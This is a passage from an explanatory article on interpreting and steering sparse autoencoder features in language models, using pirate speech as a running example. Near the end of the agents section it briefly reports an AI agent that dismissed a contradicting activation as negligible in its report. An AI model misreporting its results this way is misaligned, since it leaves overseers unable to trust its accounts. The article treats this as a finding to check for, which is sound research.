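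These results cover neurons and random directions in one model. SAE features might do better, since training selects directions useful for sparse reconstruction. Still, if four in five random directions look meaningful, a pattern among the top examples is weak evidence by itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. If a feature is most active on pirate speech in fiction, we should also look at what activates it in chat logs and news.

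### The word "pirate" and pirate speech

Top examples can also suggest the wrong concept when two concepts often occur together. People who write in pirate speech often use the word "pirate", so a feature for the word and a feature for the style could have nearly the same top examples.

Features for the word "pirate" are easy to find. Neuronpedia has one for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, labeled "references to the term 'Pirate'". It comes from an SAE that reads the residual stream before the model's first layer. At that point each vector encodes only a token and its position, so the feature can't depend on context. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia also has a feature for pirates as a topic, with a label that mentions themes related to pirates and adventure narratives.

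A feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B is labeled "mentions of the word 'pirate'", but according to Neuronpedia it is active on 0.123 percent of tokens, or about one in 800. The word is far rarer than that in ordinary text, so most of the feature's activations must be on text the label doesn't describe.

The best public candidate for a pirate-speech feature is in Gemma Scope 2, the suite from McDougall and colleagues. The feature is from the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, and Neuronpedia labels it "pirate speech, ye, aye". It is active on one token in 20,000 in a sample of chat data. A second label for it mentions only certain verbs and prepositions, such as "want" and "to". Language models wrote both labels, and the two may describe the same activations. Pirate speech is mostly ordinary words, so a feature for the style could well be active on the "to" in a pirate's sentence.

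We can separate the word from the style with a few short texts. The table shows how ideal features would behave.

| Text | Feature for the word "pirate" | Feature for pirate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Arr, the weather be fair today, matey. | inactive | active |
| I be the fiercest pirate on these seas, arr! | active | active |
| A naval court tried the pirate crew in 1722. | active | inactive |
| All those in favor, say aye. | inactive | inactive |
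| Please answer like a pirate. | active | inactive |

The line about voting tests whether a feature responds to single words such as "aye" rather than to the style as a whole. The request in the last row is in plain English, so the feature we are looking for, which detects pirate speech, should be inactive on it. A feature that prepares the model to answer in pirate speech might be active there.

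### Counting hits and misses

A handful of texts can be enough to rule out a description of a feature, but to learn how often the feature matches its description, we need to count. As an invented example, suppose 100 of the 10,000 replies are pirate talk, and the feature is active somewhere in 90 of these and in 30 others.

| Invented example | Pirate talk | Other replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
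| Feature active | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Feature inactive | 10 | 9,870 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The feature is active on 120 replies, and 90 of them are pirate talk, so its specificity is 75 percent. There are 100 pirate replies in total, so its sensitivity is 90 percent. Someone who read only the twenty replies with the strongest activations might find pirate talk in all of them and learn nothing about the 30 false alarms or the 10 pirate replies the feature missed.

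In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. The equivalent here is 9,870 out of 9,900, or 99.7 percent. Almost any rarely active feature would score about as high, so this figure is weak evidence that we have found a pirate feature.

Specificity, as the term is used for SAEs, depends on how common the concept is. If only 10 of the 10,000 replies were pirate talk and the feature worked equally well, it would be active on 9 of them and still on about 30 others, so its specificity would fall to 23 percent. Specificity measured on role-play chats may therefore be much too high for customer service logs.

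Both figures also depend on how strong an activation must be before we count it. If a higher threshold left 70 of the pirate replies and 2 of the others, specificity would rise to 97 percent and sensitivity would drop to 70 percent.

### Arabic script, where a rule can do the counting

Someone has to decide which texts contain the concept. Bricken and colleagues began with concepts that a computer can recognize by rule. The Arabic script has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. For each piece of text, the team estimated how much more probable it would be in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole:

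score = log (P(text given Arabic script) / P(text))

Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training data, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. This share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25 percent where the feature was barely active to 98 percent where the activation was above 5. Even 25 percent is nearly 200 times the share in the training data, so the weak activations were far from random.

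The feature missed some Arabic. In a random sample, it was inactive on five examples of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature for Arabic script was active in exactly those places. Where the tokenizer had split a letter into several tokens, the main feature was typically active only on the last one, and a third feature was active on the first. The SAE had divided the script among several features, so the sensitivity of any one of them understates how well the whole dictionary represents Arabic. Bricken and colleagues combined both measures in one number by calculating the correlation between the main feature's activation and the score over 40 million tokens. It was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

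The team picked this feature, along with others for Hebrew script, DNA and base64, because they were easy to test. Even so, the rule for DNA missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation, which the feature caught. Most concepts have no such rule. Bricken and colleagues mention text about fantasy games as a difficult case, and pirate speech would be no easier. A list of words like "ahoy" and "matey" would miss much of it and would wrongly include a dictionary entry for "ahoy".

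### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the proposed description of a Claude 3 Sonnet feature fitted each of about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The ratings ran from 0, for a description irrelevant to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identified it.

One feature was for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and those texts got high ratings. Its weaker activations included similar bridges, other monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The team had chosen this feature and three others because they were simple to interpret, but when they rated a random selection of features, these were also significantly more specific than the neurons in the previous layer.

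The Golden Gate Bridge feature could get high ratings on English texts even if it responded only to the bridge's English name. To check, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In all six languages, the feature's average activation over the sentence was higher than any other feature's. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

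These inputs share no string of letters, so the result is good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge itself. It is weaker evidence that the feature is highly sensitive, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about as clear an example of its subject as one can find. The feature might still miss a passing mention in a travel diary.

### Narrowing down the code-error feature

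The first examples for a more abstract feature usually fit several descriptions. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active almost continuously after a misspelled variable, "rihgt", appeared in a short Python program. The feature might have responded to bugs in Python, misspelled words, misspelled variables or errors in code generally. The team wrote new texts that should activate the feature under some of these descriptions but not others.

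The same bug in the programming languages C and Scheme also activated the feature, so it isn't limited to Python. It isn't a general typo detector either, because the same misspelling in English directions for a walk did not activate it. The team then tried code without typos and found that the feature was active on 1 / 0, a division by zero, and on a request to repeat a message −1 times. In the dataset, they also found activations on code that added text to a number and on programs that ended with an error code.

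They concluded that the feature represents many kinds of errors in code, but they didn't claim that it covers them all. They suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

The comparisons for another feature, which responds to addition, were even closer. The feature was active on the function name "bar" when the function added its two inputs, and inactive on the same name when the function multiplied them. It was active again when "bar" called another function that did the adding. The name was identical each time, so the feature had to depend on what the function does.

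Interpreting a pirate feature would require similar comparisons. One could write the same reply in plain English, in pirate speech, and in the correct English of a naval officer. A feature that is active on both the pirate and officer versions is probably about the sea.

### What weak activations mean

The Arabic-script feature and the features in Claude all became less specific as their activations got weaker. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations, which differ in whether a weak activation carries any information about the text.

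The model may use activation strength to represent confidence. A weak activation of a pirate-speech feature on "Aye, I'll do it" would then represent a reasonable but often wrong guess that the text is pirate speech. Strength may also measure how typical an example is, with weak activations on related ideas. For example, a feature in Gemma 2 27B responds to mentions of "pirate" and, according to one of its labels on Neuronpedia, less strongly to names such as "Viking".

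Overlap between directions is another possible explanation. When many directions share a space, interference like that between the three arrows can be positive, so the ReLU doesn't remove it. In that case, the model itself may have trouble telling the concepts apart. Another possibility is that the model keeps the features distinct but the SAE might have separated them badly.

A description can also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in the weak activations. Templeton and colleagues describe a transit infrastructure feature that activated strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. It also activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. The feature may represent getting through or across something, with transport as the most common case.

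A test that identifies Arabic text by its Unicode blocks can count a correct activation as a mistake, because the spaces and line breaks in an Arabic passage don't belong to those blocks.

Templeton and colleagues found that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much to the reconstruction error, which suggests that weak activations are only noise. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, went further and trained SAEs whose features can only be 0 or 1. These features were easier to interpret, but the reconstruction error rose and more features were active extremely often without any clear meaning. When the team adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features are active, ordinary SAEs scored slightly higher. So the variation in strength seems to carry some information, which an SAE with binary features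 has to represent in another way.

A common reason for ignoring weak activations is that strong ones affect the model's output more. In a one-layer model, this follows almost directly from the arithmetic. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues admit that the argument rests on conjectures and heuristics. The argument also doesn't help someone who wants to count the pirate replies in a dataset, because a feature may have many more weak activations than strong ones.

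### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

To estimate specificity, we collect texts on which the feature is active and check perhaps a hundred of them for the concept. To estimate sensitivity, we need texts that contain the concept, and we have to find them without using the feature. In the invented dataset, one reply in a hundred is pirate talk, so we would have to check all 10,000 replies to find 100 examples.

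Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do this judging for four concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. For each concept, Claude read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated how relevant the concept was to each snippet, from 0 to 10. Too few snippets were about the bridge to test its feature. The other three features were inactive on most of the snippets that contained their concept. For example, the brain sciences feature was inactive on a passage about molecules that stop nerve fibers from growing through scar tissue, and the tourist attractions feature was inactive on one about Angkor Wat.

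Other features were active on some of the examples that the main features missed, much as with Arabic script. One was active near the word "brain", often where the main brain-science feature was not. A feature for the history of tourist attractions was active in every snippet with a rating of 9 or more. But the researchers couldn't account for all the clear examples of a concept by combining features they understood. They presented the work as preliminary, and it covers only three features, but Templeton and colleagues had selected those three as clear cases.

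A result like this could mean that the feature misses examples of its concept, or that the description is broader than the feature. For example, if a feature responds only to pirates' greetings and we call it a pirate-speech feature, it will seem to miss most pirate speech.

Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In an SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested scored high on interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

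The team checked whether bad writing caused these failures by having annotators compare the generated texts with real examples, without knowing which were which. The annotators rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave real examples the same rating 83 percent of the time, so bad writing explains little of the result.

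Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Feature absorption is one possible cause, but average sensitivity also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to prevent absorption.

Averages around 0.9 are compatible with the results for Anthropic's three features, which missed most examples, because the two methods measure different things. Tian and colleagues' scores measure whether a feature is reliable on texts like its known examples. If all fifteen texts contain "arrr", the new ones probably will too, and a feature that misses every other kind of pirate talk can still get a perfect score. Measuring how much of the concept the feature covers requires a search through texts chosen for the concept. Tian and colleagues also left out features that were too rare or that needed more context than a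 short snippet, which excluded 79 percent of those in the largest dictionaries.

Translation is another way to get texts with a known meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet. Using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, Karne selected features whose labels described content and that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. These features were inactive on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They were also inactive on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, although the two differ only in their letters.

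Karne points out that the fourfold gap is an upper limit, because the selection favored features that work in English and Russian. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss. The selection doesn't bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, which shows that a feature can depend on spelling even when its label is about meaning. So although the Golden Gate Bridge feature works in six languages, other features may not work across languages.

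### What the texts cannot settle

Suppose a feature passes all these tests. It is active on pirate talk in all our datasets, with or without the word "pirate", and inactive on histories of piracy. We then know that the model's activation vectors differ between pirate speech and other text, and that the feature picks up the difference. But we don't know whether the model uses that difference unless we change the feature and check the effect. The model starts with different vectors for "matey" and "friend", and since every layer adds to the residual stream, traces of that difference can persist even if no later layer uses them.

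The dataset also limits which features we can read. Neuronpedia's sample for the pirate-speech feature in Gemma 3 contains 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens. At a rate of one token in 20,000, the feature would be active on about 6,000 of them. In a collection of legal contracts it might never be active, and we couldn't tell it from a dead feature. The data used to train a dictionary also affects which features it contains. Goodfire found features for graphic descriptions of crime in its Llama dictionaries and traced them to the chats it had used for training, but someone who ran only recipes through the model would have no reason to suspect they exist. If we suspect that a feature is inactive only because the dataset lacks suitable texts, we can add some, such as a few hundred pirate replies for the pirate-speech feature, and run the dataset again.

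## Naming features automatically and checking the names

Interpreting one feature properly means reading dozens of texts and making several comparisons. At ten minutes per feature, interpreting every feature in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama would take about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. So researchers have a language model read the texts and write a short label for each feature, and then use a model to test the label.

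### From examples to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked it for a short description of what the snippets had in common, which became the feature's label. They set aside other snippets, some that activated the feature and some that didn't, to test the label.

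By one estimate, labeling a million features costs about $200. Some features get no label because they never activate in the text examined. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the features in an average layer were inactive across all 10 million tokens.

The label depends on which snippets the labeling model is given. On average, snippets from the whole range of activation strengths produced better labels than the strongest snippets alone, but the result varied by feature. For one feature, the strongest snippets produced a label about the concept of a buffer, which was 74 percent correct at predicting which texts activate the feature. The wider sample produced a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it was 93 percent correct. For another feature, the strongest snippets produced a clear label about food that was 89 percent correct,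 while the wider sample produced a vague one about words near prepositions and articles that did little better than guessing.

### What the scores reward

A good label should let someone who has never seen the feature's examples predict where it will be active. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI turned this idea into a score when they had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 received a label and a text and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This method, called simulation, gives higher scores to labels that identify the exact tokens. It takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually apply it to only a few texts on which the feature is active. The score therefore drops only slightly when a label also fits many texts on which the feature is inactive.

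Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that take less compute and have yes-or-no answers. Detection tests whether a label describes the right kind of text. A model receives the label and a mix of texts and picks those that should activate the feature. Fuzzing tests whether the label describes the right tokens. Some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether the marks fit the label.

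The scores can differ widely for the same label. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. It describes the words that activate the feature, such as "is", well enough, but such verbs occur in almost any text. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which requires predicting the part of the address that activates the feature.

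For features in Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. A typical automatic label leads to a wrong answer on about a quarter of the texts. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted their texts. The table compares the tests by their agreement with these ratings and by their estimated cost, using 100 texts per feature. The last test uses a small model to turn the label and the texts into vectors (embeddings) and measures how similar the vectors are.

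| Test | Cost for 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding similarity | $50 | 0.32 |

By these estimates, testing a label by detection costs almost thirty times as much as writing it.

The rubric that Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus allows for partial matches. A 1 means the label is only vaguely related to the text, or related to a part of it far from the active token. A 2 means the label is loosely related to the active token or fits the words nearby. But Claude saw only texts on which the feature was active, so a label couldn't lose points for also fitting texts that leave the feature inactive. For example, the label "the speech of sailors" could still get top scores for a pirate-speech feature.

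### Two labels for one pirate feature

Suppose a feature responds to pirate speech, and in each of its ten strongest examples a pirate introduces himself with a line like "I be the pirate Redbeard, arr!" A labeling model might propose "mentions pirates" or "speaks like a pirate", and both fit all ten examples.

We could run a detection test with these ten texts and ten random ones on which the feature is inactive. The random texts are about recipes, football and tax law, so both labels get 20 out of 20. We then replace five of the pirate texts with ones that don't contain the word "pirate", such as "Hoist yer mug, matey", and five of the random texts with plain English about piracy, such as "The navy arrested three pirates off Somalia." The label "speaks like a pirate" still gets 20 out of 20. The label "mentions pirates" gives the wrong answer on all ten new texts, so its score drops to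 chance level, 10 out of 20.

Random texts make the test too easy because they rarely contain the same words in a different context. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder comparison texts from those that activate features with similar directions.

Goodfire made its own test harder in a similar way. In the basic version, a model uses the label to tell a text that activates the feature from one that doesn't. In the harder version, Goodfire finds the ten labels closest in meaning to the one being tested. For a pirate-speech feature, these might include labels for piracy, sailing and old-fashioned English. Goodfire then shows a model the label with four texts, one from the right feature and three distractors, and repeats this ten times. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Goodfire concluded that its labels could distinguish even similar features, but Paulo and colleagues cite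 the same work as showing that a significant fraction of labels fail to distinguish similar features.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents search for the feature that best matches a given concept, includes a real example similar to the pirate case. For Portuguese, one agent tested a candidate feature on a Portuguese sentence, its translations and an English text about Portugal. The activation was 26.3 on the Portuguese sentence, 1.8 on the Spanish translation and zero on both English texts, so the feature responds to the language rather than to Portugal as a topic.

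### Where labels go wrong

Goodfire found that its pipeline worked poorly on many of the most influential features, because these are often active on punctuation or on the special markers in a conversation. Claude typically labeled such features by the punctuation or marker itself instead of the information about earlier text that the model stores there. For example, a feature that prepares the model to answer in pirate speech could be labeled "start of the assistant's turn", which correctly describes the token but wouldn't help someone find the feature.

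A label can also correctly describe the input that activates a feature but miss the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about business and financial competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

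To find the tokens that a feature promotes, the team multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last vector into next-token scores. They then based a label on the highest-scoring tokens. Finding these tokens takes one multiplication and no dataset. Another method was to increase the feature's activation while the model ran and see which tokens' scores changed most.

One study tested whether labels describe what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In the input test, a model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge model saw text generated with the feature amplified, alongside text generated with each of two other features amplified, and had to pick the text that matched the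 label. Labels based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels based on the tokens a feature promotes did better on the output test. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined the two sources generally did best on both tests.

The team compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41 percent of the features and had no clear relation for 13 percent. Even a label that perfectly describes the texts that activate a pirate feature might therefore poorly describe what happens when someone increases the feature's activation.

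Other labels are too broad. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, examined a feature whose automatic label described negative contractions with "n't", but the feature was active on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". In their test of sensitivity, Tian and colleagues found that adding the automatic label to the instructions for writing new texts made those texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to labels that are too general.

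Even an accurate label may describe something trivial. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies with random weights, and found similar fuzzing scores in many settings. Features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to label. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has captured anything the model learned.

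### Labels from tags

A different approach is to start with labels that people have already given to texts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. They treated each feature as a detector for each tag. The detector predicts the tag if the feature is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and the match score is

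score = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + w × false alarms + misses)

If w is 1, this is the F1 score, a standard way to combine specificity and sensitivity. Jørgensen and Hansen made w larger for common tags, so that scores for common and rare tags would be comparable. With their settings, w is about 10 for a tag on 1 percent of posts.

The weight can change which threshold looks best. In the invented dataset of 10,000 replies, a low threshold gave 90 hits, 30 false alarms and 10 misses, and a higher one gave 70 hits, 2 false alarms and 30 misses. Their F1 scores are nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.81. With w at 10, the higher threshold scores much better, at 0.74 compared with 0.37. Jørgensen and Hansen think this helps because users often leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing. A stricter threshold favors posts that are mainly about the topic.

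They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, after removing rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. When they turned these features up, the model's text matched their labels better than it did for randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia labels. Better labels explain only part of the difference, because the selected features also did better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. The method is also limited to the available tags, and a history forum is unlikely to have a tag for pirate speech, though it may well have one for piracy.

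### Agents that test their own labels

Since 2025, several teams have built agents that propose labels for features, write texts to test them, and revise the labels based on the resulting activations. Han and colleagues' agent, built on GPT-5, starts with several possible labels for a feature and accepts, rejects or refines each one. For the contraction feature, it tested "won't" and "don't" and narrowed the label to "can't".

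The team compared these labels with ones from Neuronpedia's method on three models, using ten features from each of four layers per model. In one test, a model wrote sentences from the label alone, and a sentence succeeded if it activated the feature at more than half the strength of its strongest known example. The average success rate across the twelve layers rose from 30 to 59 percent. Simulation scores rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The first test favors narrow labels. For example, a model given the label "pirate greetings" would write sentences that reliably activate a pirate-speech feature, even though the label leaves out most of what the feature responds to.

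In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that shouldn't. One feature's first label was about knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting. The revised labels added that the feature responds to informal French.

Their overall figures are less convincing than this example. A revised label ranked first for 79 percent of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was ranked against up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, a revision ranked first only 64 percent of the time, so the original label did better than chance.

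The agents that Tan and colleagues tested were good at designing contrasting texts to test a candidate feature. While looking for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 33 on sentences about real cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" (44) and "Catalytic converter" (25), and correctly rejected the candidate because it detected the letters "cat". Across 20 concepts, the best agent scored 93 out of 100 for separating texts with the concept from texts without it, close to the 99 scored by reference features that experts chose.

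The agents were less reliable at reading their own results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 chose a candidate that was more active on the English translation (4.5) than on the Portuguese original (3.8). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature about clinical symptoms when it measured an activation of 70 on a medical history with no symptoms, which it dismissed as negligible in its report. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system keeps the test texts and activations for each label, so a person can check for mistakes like these.

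## Changing a feature and watching the output

Researchers use steering to test whether a feature affects what the model writes. They change the feature's value while the model runs and compare the output with what the model writes without the change.

### How to edit one feature

The edit takes place at the layer that the SAE reads. There, a token's activation vector x is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the reconstruction error e:

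x = x̂ + e

Researchers run x through the encoder, give one feature a new value, run the decoder, and add the same error e to the result. The model's remaining layers then continue from the edited vector. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the other features cancel out, and the whole procedure comes down to

edited x = x + (v − fᵢ) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's original activation, v is its new value and dᵢ is its direction. Adding the error back keeps everything the SAE failed to capture unchanged. Templeton and colleagues make the edit at every token position.

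Some researchers fix a feature's value, which many papers call clamping, while others add a set amount of its direction. Suppose a pirate feature has an activation of 3 on one token and 0 on the next. Fixing it at 8 adds 5 on the first token and 8 on the second, whereas adding 8 to both tokens' activations brings them to 11 and 8. Researchers remove a feature by fixing it at zero, which here subtracts 3 on the first token and leaves the second unchanged. They can also fix a feature at a negative value, which the encoder never outputs, so that the vector it contributes points opposite to the feature's direction.

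Strength has no standard unit. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data, so 10 means ten times that maximum. Other teams use standard deviations of the feature's activation, or multiply the direction by a number. A strength of 10 may therefore be a far larger change in one paper than in another.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get interesting results, typically to between −10 and 10 times its maximum. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas in ordinary text several related features would be active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token forever.

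### The pirate astronomer

In its 2024 demonstration, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B to describe the Andromeda Galaxy and raised the pirate feature in steps. Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 on how coherent it was and how much it sounded like a pirate.

At a strength of 0.4, a few bits of pirate speech appeared. At around 0.5, the style changed completely and Claude's rating jumped. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, apart from the size of the galaxy. At 1, many were wrong, and Llama gave much more everyday quantities in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the answer still got a high rating because Goodfire hadn't asked Claude to check the facts.

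Goodfire says that nobody knows how steering damages the recall of facts. The knots in the answer suggest that the pirate direction carries something about seafaring as well as a style of speech. One possible reason is that pushing one feature also moves features with similar directions. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) show that if two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 of the first moves the vector by 2 along the second. A pirate feature with close neighbors for ships and sailing would bring some of both into the answer. They also found that features in crowded neighborhoods tend to need less strength to produce a given effect, so no single strength suits every feature.

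The demonstration covers one feature and one question. Goodfire's post doesn't define its strength scale, so we can't tell whether 0.5 is within the feature's normal range. Goodfire has deprecated the demo and the programming interface, according to a February 2026 notice on the same page. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to use the SAE that Goodfire released in January 2025 and write the steering code themselves.

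### Bridges, bugs and sums

The best-known steering results come from Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. When they fixed the transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge in an answer that otherwise wouldn't have included one.

Raising and lowering the code-error feature both changed Claude's output. The team gave Claude a correct Python function that adds two numbers, followed by a call to add 1 and 2. With the feature set to three times its maximum, Claude predicted an error message instead of the answer. They then used the version with the misspelled variable, which does cause an error, and set the feature to minus five times its maximum. Claude predicted 3, the output of the program without the bug. When they also added the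 marker that begins a new line of Python to the end of the prompt, Claude rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. The team calls this last result delicate because it depends on the details of the prompt.

Claude was shown a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked what it returns for 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. When the addition feature was set to five times its maximum activation, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

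In each case, the researchers labeled the feature based on texts that activate it, then turned it up on text where it was inactive. The output changed as they would expect from the label. The addition result is the most informative. A direction that merely made the bridge's name more likely could produce much of the bridge talk, but to get 3, Claude had to apply the wrong operation to the numbers it was given.

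These are selected examples, though, and not every label predicts the effect of steering so well. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on features related to social bias. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) cites that study as evidence that a label can describe when a feature is active but fail to predict what steering it does.

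### From extreme strengths to ordinary use

Fixing a feature at ten times its maximum in the SAE's training data may make later layers react in ways they never do on ordinary text. For example, a neuron in a later layer might turn on only when the pirate feature is above 6. If the feature never gets above 5 on real text, the neuron plays no part in how the model normally handles pirate speech. Fixing the feature at 50 turns the neuron on, and the neuron may then cause the model to talk like a pirate.

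To find out what a feature does at its ordinary strength, researchers can ablate it, which means removing it while the model processes a text where it is active, and measure how the probability of the next token changes. Ablating every active feature separately takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. This estimate, called attribution, multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which the output score changes when that activation changes slightly.

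Templeton and colleagues compared these measures on two prompts. Attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the true effect of removing a feature, while activation had a correlation of only 0.12. So the features that are most active on a text are generally not the ones that matter most for the next token. The addition feature was among the ten features with the strongest attribution when Claude worked out the result of code that adds. We therefore have stronger evidence that Claude normally uses this feature than that Llama normally uses the pirate feature, for which we know only the effect of turning it up.

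Goodfire used a similar estimate in its demo for Llama 3 8B to suggest features worth steering. It measured each feature's effect on the score of the predicted token, relative to the average score of all tokens, and summed the effects over all positions in the text. Using only the largest effect at any one position was much less reliable.

### Why turning a feature down often fails

Goodfire found that turning up a single feature was normally enough to produce a behavior, even when the dictionary contained "echo" features that were active on similar inputs. Preventing a behavior was harder and often required setting several features to negative values. Goodfire suggests that this difference comes from self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for something missing. These later parts may restore a removed feature but amplify an added one.

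This makes a failed suppression hard to interpret. Suppose we ask Llama for a pirate story, fix the pirate feature at zero, and still get a pirate story. Another feature may have carried the same information, or later layers may have restored it. Or Llama may never have relied on the pirate feature.

Changing some features has little or no effect, even though they look very similar to others that steer well. Goodfire suspects that the model builds these less responsive features over several layers, including layers after the one the SAE reads. An edit would then change only part of the feature, and the later layers would add the rest as usual.

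*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) found that duplicates also make it harder to choose which features to turn up. Researchers often compare features' activations on two sets of texts, such as positive and negative ones, and steer with the features whose activations differ most. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features from such a ranking and replaced the next 50 with 50 chosen at random from those ranked 50 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

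They attribute this to features that share a concept and have similar directions, but differ in how active they are. For example, two features for pirate speech might change the output in the same way, while only one of them ranks high. To address this, they add the close neighbors of the top features. With one ranking method, this raised the success rate at making Llama 2 7B's text less toxic from 80.8 to 85.3 percent. In Gemma 2 2B, the same change made almost no difference (73.77 and 73.79 percent).

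Removing a feature entirely may also be more than the task requires. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared suppressing features completely with suppressing them partially. With partial suppression, SAE features gave more precise control over a concept than the model's own neurons did. The method that damaged the model's predictions least based the amount of suppression on how the feature's activations differ between concepts.

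### What steering costs

The wrong facts about Andromeda are one example of a wider problem. O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with a single feature that makes it refuse more requests. They then gave it three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), and GSM8K (math word problems).

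| Phi-3 Mini | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

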